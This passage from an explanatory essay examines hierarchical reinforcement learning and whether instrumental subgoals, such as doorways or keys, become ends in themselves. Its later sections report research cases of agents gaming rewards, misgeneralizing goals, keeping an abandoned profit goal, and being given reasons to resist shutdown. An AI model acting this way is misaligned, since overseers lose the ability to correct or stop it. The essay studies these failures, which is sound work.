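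Models trained on random walks through the same graphs, or on paths that visit every state exactly once, did not develop this preference, so learning the layout was not enough to produce it. Li and McClelland therefore suggest that the preference comes from the pressure to find efficient routes for many different journeys. The shortest paths for one journey may be equally common in training, but a central state also appears in the solutions to many other journeys.

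A model can prefer certain paths without having a subgoal. Li and McClelland looked for subgoals in models that could fill in the missing states of a path in any order. The models tended to fill in low-betweenness states early and late in the process and high-betweenness states in the middle, whereas a model that planned as people seem to would fill in the bottleneck first. The models were more confident that the high-betweenness states belonged somewhere on the path, but apparently less confident of their exact positions. The experiment also provides little evidence about strict bottlenecks, because a state that lies on every path can't affect which path a model prefers.

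Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, found clearer subgoals. They recorded agents visiting coloured locations in a set order, in a grid world and with a simulated four-legged robot. They then trained models to predict the agents' next actions without giving the models the agents' goals. In the grid world, a simple classifier could identify the current subgoal from the model's internal activity. In both environments, each subgoal had its own small adjustment to that activity that made the model go to that location. By applying these adjustments in a new order, the researchers got the models to complete longer tasks than any in the training data.

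They then trained a second network, without labels, to find such adjustments and when to switch between them. Reinforcement learning that chose among these adjustments solved tasks that could not be solved by training the model action by action. This is good evidence that a model can learn reusable subgoals just by predicting behaviour.

The subgoals were the coloured locations that the recorded agents had been heading for. These were not bottlenecks, though, because an agent could reach one without passing through any other. The layout of the walls and colours varied between tasks, so no particular doorway could have been useful in all of them. The tasks did share a set of colours to visit, and the models learned to represent those. We can't tell from this experiment what would happen if the tasks shared a doorway instead.

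### When a bottleneck is the best choice

Researchers do not generally agree on what a good hierarchy looks like. Klissarov and colleagues treat bottleneck discovery as one of several approaches. They judge a hierarchy by whether it helps an agent explore, work out which decisions led to a result, or reuse what it has learned, and by whether these benefits eventually outweigh the effort of finding the hierarchy.

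The seven-state maze illustrates when a bottleneck would be the best subgoal. Suppose an agent can have just one option, which takes it from any state to a fixed subgoal. The agent must reach its goal by a shortest path, and we count each single step or use of the option as one decision. The table gives the total decisions for three sets of journeys, with the lowest in bold.

| Journeys | No option | Option to D | Option to R1 | Option to R2 |
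|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 42 journeys between two different states | 92 | **76** | 77 | 83 |
| The 9 journeys from the left room to the right room | 30 | 24 | **15** | 22 |
| The 6 journeys from other states to R2 | 15 | 13 | 10 | **6** |

When the agent has a single goal, the best subgoal is the goal itself, which is the whole-task option that Jinnai and colleagues describe. When the agent must cross from left to right to reach several goals, the best subgoal is R1, the last state that all the journeys share. The door is best only when the journeys go in both directions and cover the whole maze, and then by a margin of only one decision.

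A limit on the number of options matters too. If the agent had an option for each of the seven states, it could reach any state with one decision, and the door option would be no more useful than the others. But it would have to learn seven options and choose among them each time. Bottleneck subgoals make sense when learning or considering another option takes a lot of time or computation, because one bottleneck subgoal can serve many goals.

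The layout also has to stay the same long enough for the door option to make up for the decisions used to learn it. The option saves 16 decisions over the 42 journeys, or about 0.38 per journey. If learning it takes as many as 1,000 decisions, the door has to stay in place for about 2,600 journeys before the option saves that many.

An agent trained on many tasks in a stable environment, with a limited set of skills and some cost for planning, would therefore have good reason to adopt subgoals at or near bottlenecks. The same conditions could lead it to adopt some convergent instrumental goals, such as fetching a key that opens many doors. In the maze with an off state, they wouldn't lead it to make staying switched on a subgoal, because an option for staying on would not shorten any of its journeys. The agent could still learn to avoid the off state through its ordinary choice of actions.

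## Can a subgoal come to be pursued for its own sake?

An option for reaching the doorway gets an artificial reward for arriving there, whatever the agent's task. While the option runs, the doorway is in effect the agent's final goal. The higher-level policy and the stopping rule keep the doorway a means to other goals. The policy chooses the option only when going to the doorway seems worthwhile, and the stopping rule ends the option on arrival so that the agent can do something else.

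Either part can fail. If the option earned a reward for every step in the doorway and had no stopping rule, the agent would stand there forever. If the higher-level policy overrates the option, the agent will walk to the doorway even when its goal is in the room it is leaving. An option can also do harm when both parts work, because its policy ignores everything except the subgoal.

### Costs on the way to the doorway

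*Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the last problem with a two-room maze that has a field of penalties between the start and the doorway. Each step into the field gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal in the other room gives a reward of 1. The best route goes around the field in 18 steps. With γ at 0.99, its discounted return is 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.84. An option that takes the shortest path to the doorway goes straight through the field.

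The researchers gave a planner accurate models of the single steps and of this option. The planner still found the best policy, but more slowly than with single steps alone, because in each state it had to consider an extra choice, which was rarely part of a good route.

Their remedy is the *reward-respecting subtask*. The option now collects the main task's rewards along the way, and when it stops in state s it also receives

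$$z(s)=\hat v(s)+(\bar w-w)\,x(s)$$

where v̂(s) is the agent's current estimate of the value of s, x(s) is the strength of the feature that the option aims for, w is that feature's weight in the estimate, and w̄ is one of the highest values the weight takes over time. In the maze, the feature is simply being in the doorway, and stopping there is worth 1. A single step into the field would cancel that gain, while the detour reduces it only slightly through discounting. The best option therefore goes around, and it made planning much faster than single steps alone.

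This formula is designed to overvalue the subgoal. If z(s) were just the estimated value, the option would just solve the main task again. Sutton and colleagues recommend such subtasks only for features whose weight is sometimes high and sometimes low, so that the agent has an option ready when the feature matters. The higher-level policy still has to recognise when that is. The remedy also covers only penalties included in the main reward, so an option would still break a vase in its path if the main task didn't penalise that.

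### Choosing the option too often

Klissarov and colleagues warn that badly matched options can make exploration much worse. Suppose an untrained agent in the original two-room maze chooses at random among four single steps and an option that leads to the doorway from anywhere in the left room. Its goal is the corner of that room farthest from the doorway, 15 steps away. After each use of the option, the agent has only about a 4% chance of taking the next 15 steps without choosing the option again. Even then, most sequences of 15 random steps don't lead to the corner.

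This agent is choosing at random, though an observer might conclude that it wants to be in the doorway. Learning usually corrects the problem, because the option's estimated value falls when using it doesn't lead to reward.

The problem can return when the task changes, because the agent's estimates still reflect the old task. This happened to one of McGovern and Barto's agents when the goal moved. A skill can also be too rigid for a new situation. Klissarov and colleagues describe a door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door, which needs an unusual push and jiggle. These mistakes are temporary if the agent keeps learning and can still use single steps, but an agent whose training has ended may repeat them indefinitely.

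### Adding the subgoal to the main reward

The danger is greater when the main reward includes a bonus for the subgoal, because the higher-level policy then has no incentive to move on. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small bonus can be enough. Its example environment has three states: a waiting state with a reward of 0, a means with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward M. An agent that tries to leave the waiting state succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. From the means, it can stay or move to the goal, which sends it back to the waiting state.

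With M at 100 and ε at 0.01, the average reward is about 0.97 per step for an agent that always tries to move on. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the means a reward of 5. Staying there then earns 5 per step, while always trying to move on earns an average of only about 1.03, because each visit to the goal leads to a long wait. The agent therefore stays and gets −1 per step under the true reward, the worst possible result. Any reward above 0.99 for the means, about 1% of the goal's reward, has the same effect.

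According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is vulnerable when the agent can't often revisit the states with high reward but can often revisit some state that leads to high reward and has a true reward well below average. A doorway can meet these conditions if reaching the goal ends the episode, since the agent can stay in the doorway indefinitely.

Agents have come to pursue subgoals for their own sake in practice. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. Agents trained with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In a boat-racing game, an agent that earned points for hitting targets along the course went in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly. In a 1998 experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned rewards for getting closer to its destination and learned to circle it.

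Human feedback can produce such a reward without anyone intending it. People who compare two short clips of behaviour tend to prefer the one that brings the agent closer to success, but common learning methods assume that people judge only the immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that when each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the learned reward equals the value of each state, apart from a constant. The agent is therefore rewarded for being close to the goal as if that were an end in itself.

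They also describe how this could make an agent resist shutdown. Suppose people want the agent to shut down, and the learned reward function rewards each step towards shutdown. The agent then has a reason to stay on and keep collecting those rewards. Omohundro's chess robot stays on as a means to another goal, whereas this agent stays on because it is rewarded for approaching shutdown.

A designer can reward progress without creating these traps. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proposed adding a reward of γφ(s′) − φ(s) for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor and φ is any score the designer gives each state. If φ is 1 in the doorway and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9, the agent receives 0.9 for entering the doorway, −0.1 for each further step there, and −1 for leaving. After discounting, these rewards add up to zero for a visit of any length. They encourage an untrained agent to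 try the doorway, but they don't change which policy is best.

### The best rewards for a limited learner

Rewarding a means can improve performance, even when the means has no value in itself. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, searched for the reward function that makes a Q-learning agent do best in a limited lifetime. The agent learned from the reward, but the researchers judged it by a separate score, which they called *fitness*.

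In the first experiment, the agent lived for 75,000 steps in a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps. Food was in one corner and water in another, and the corners varied between lifetimes. The agent's fitness rose by 1 for each step it was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step.

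The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each giving a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. This was the best one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry most of the time, so the top row mattered most. In that row, the reward was slightly lower, by 0.04, when the agent was thirsty than when it was not. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based on fitness alone also penalised thirst in this way. Some reward functions penalised thirst so heavily that the agent drank too much and ate too little.

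A second experiment put food in two closed boxes. The agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized the moment of opening a box slightly less than ordinary hunger. With this reward, the agent learned to open empty boxes and was ready to eat as soon as food appeared. An agent rewarded only for fitness had to learn the connection between boxes and food after the food arrived.

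In both experiments, the best reward function made the agent pursue a means for its own sake. The agent would have had a reason to open the boxes even if food had never appeared in them. But the search over reward functions, not the agent's own learning, produced this goal. The goal helped because the agent had limited time to discover how drinking or opening boxes would help it. Sorg, Singh and Lewis similarly argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-designed internal rewards can help an agent achieve its designer's goals.

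A thirsty agent has to drink before it can eat, so drinking is a strict bottleneck. The gaps in the barriers were bottlenecks too, but the reward functions could not depend on the agent's location, so the search could not have found one that rewarded reaching a gap. The experiments therefore support rewarding some useful intermediate conditions, but they don't show that reaching a doorway should be rewarded.

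### Keys without enough chests

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that kept pursuing a subgoal that the main reward never covered. The agent moved through mazes containing keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, while picking up a key earned nothing. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still kept collecting keys.

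In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, which delayed its reward and lowered its discounted score. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had, instead of opening chests. Langosco and colleagues describe this behaviour but do not report how many keys the agent collected. They suggest that the agent had learned to collect as many keys as possible because keys gave it more frequent signs of progress than chests did.

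Having one key is a strict bottleneck for opening a chest, but having a spare is not. The agent seems to have learned that keys are good but not when they stop being useful, which it had no opportunity to discover in its training mazes.

It is less clear that the agent had "collect keys" as a final goal. Langosco and colleagues define an agent's goal by its behaviour, and in a related experiment using the game CoinRun, they found that two parts of the same agent were inconsistent. The part that estimates value gave its highest scores to positions beside the wall at the end of the level. But when they made the wall passable, the part that chooses actions moved the agent through it all 114 times the agent got there. An agent whose only final goal was to reach the wall would have stopped or turned back.

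In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how much training it takes to prevent this. In their version of the task, most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training, the agent kept giving keys too much priority until about 10% of the training mazes had plentiful keys. In a simpler task about finding cheese, 1% was enough.

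Their theory explains why a few examples may not be enough. If scores range from 0 to 1, an agent that fails completely in 1% of training mazes loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can therefore leave the mistake in place.

One proposed remedy is to train the agent more often in mazes where it has high *regret*, the difference between the best possible score and its own. An agent that collects too many keys has high regret in mazes with few chests, so it will see more of those mazes. When the best score was calculated exactly, the most flexible method tested avoided the problem even when only 1 in 100,000 of the original mazes had plentiful keys. But when the best score was estimated from the agent's own attempts, the same method did worse than ordinary training. The agent rarely got a high score by chance in mazes with few chests, so the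 estimates of its regret there were too low.

Greater ability does not necessarily solve the problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans using a learned model of the world and a learned estimate of reward. If that estimate overvalues keys, a better model of the world will help the agent collect useless keys more efficiently.

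### Language models that have to switch goals

Researchers have recently tested whether a language model acting as an agent will drop an intermediate goal once it has served its purpose. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, use *intrinsification* to mean an AI system adopting an instrumental goal, such as making money, as a permanent objective. To look for early signs of it, they had models manage a simulated share portfolio. They assigned each agent the goal of minimising the emissions of the companies in its portfolio, but told it to maximise profits first as a step towards that goal. The agent then had to notice when the first phase was complete, switch to low-emission companies and sell its high-emission shares.

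The longer the first phase lasted, the worse the agents were at switching. GPT-4o mini failed to switch fully after a first phase of just 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet invested all its new money correctly, even after 64 steps, and only occasionally failed to sell old shares. In general, the agents were worse at selling old shares than at choosing new ones.

Most agents did much better when the researchers replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, which suggests that they had not simply lost track of an instruction many pages back. When the researchers instead replaced the agent's own earlier replies with nonsense, its later performance got worse as the number of nonsense replies grew. This suggests that the agents were imitating their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. Such imitation is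 closer to a habit than to a new final goal.

There was also some evidence that the goals agents reported had changed. At the end of runs that included messages pressing for profits, the researchers asked each agent to state its goal. GPT-4o mini usually stated a different goal from the one it was assigned, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the switching test with newer models and reversed the goals, so that cutting emissions was the temporary one. The models consistently recognised that the first phase was over. Most then followed the assigned goal closely, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not fully follow it.

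The researchers also had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini ten steps after the goal was due to change. When the first phase had lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the portfolio within the next ten steps. Most of the others invested new money according to the new goal but kept shares that GPT-4o mini had bought for the old goal and that they should have sold.

These experiments test whether an agent obeys an instruction to stop, which is similar to testing an option's stopping rule. They don't show whether training can give a language model a lasting desire for something that was once only useful. Arike and colleagues limit their conclusions to goals given in the prompt and leave goals acquired in training to future research.

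### Dropping a means that no longer helps

There is a good argument that an agent that plans well shouldn't come to pursue a subgoal for its own sake. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* observes that people don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know the chocolate is gone. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* similarly explains that an event's instrumental value depends on what it is expected to lead to, and changes when that expectation changes.

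The seven-state maze shows how this works for a doorway. Suppose the agent is in L1, γ is 0.9, and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. If the goal is R2, the optimal value is 0.73 at L1 and 0.9 at the door, so the agent should head for the door. If the goal moves to L2, the optimal value is 1 at L1 and still 0.9 at the door, so the agent should stay away from the door. A planner that recalculates these values drops the subgoal immediately, even if the door was on the way to every previous goal. Convergence alone therefore does not turn a means into a final goal.

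Some language models seem to value means in this way. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested models on 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible outcomes. In one scenario, the first situation led to the good outcome 70% of the time and the second only 20% of the time. If the good outcome is worth 1 and the bad one 0, the situations should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. More capable models' preferences fitted this pattern better, which suggests they valued the situations for what they led to. But a model can state consistent preferences without acting on them, and the scenarios did not test whether a model would abandon a strategy it had long followed.

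The informal post *An analogy that points at one way I think the instrumental/terminal goal distinction is confused* challenges the sharp distinction between means and ends. It argues that people's strategies for achieving their early values "become crystallized" and give rise to further strategies, until replacing the original ones would disrupt too much else. On this view, we should ask how easily an agent can replace a goal, not whether the goal is final. The keys-and-chests agent fits this description well, since more varied training can change its behaviour but nothing in a new maze makes it replace its goal.

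Convergence can make this kind of persistence more likely, because an agent has few chances to learn when to drop a means that helps with nearly every training task. In the two-room maze with goals spread evenly over both rooms, an agent starting on the left doesn't need the doorway for about half of them, so it gets plenty of practice at ignoring the doorway. In Turner and colleagues' grid world, avoiding shutdown was optimal for 10/11 of reward functions. If an agent trained on tasks in those proportions, it could learn to accept shutdown from only about 9% of them. That is slightly below the share of mazes with plentiful keys that Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agent needed, though the required share will vary between environments.
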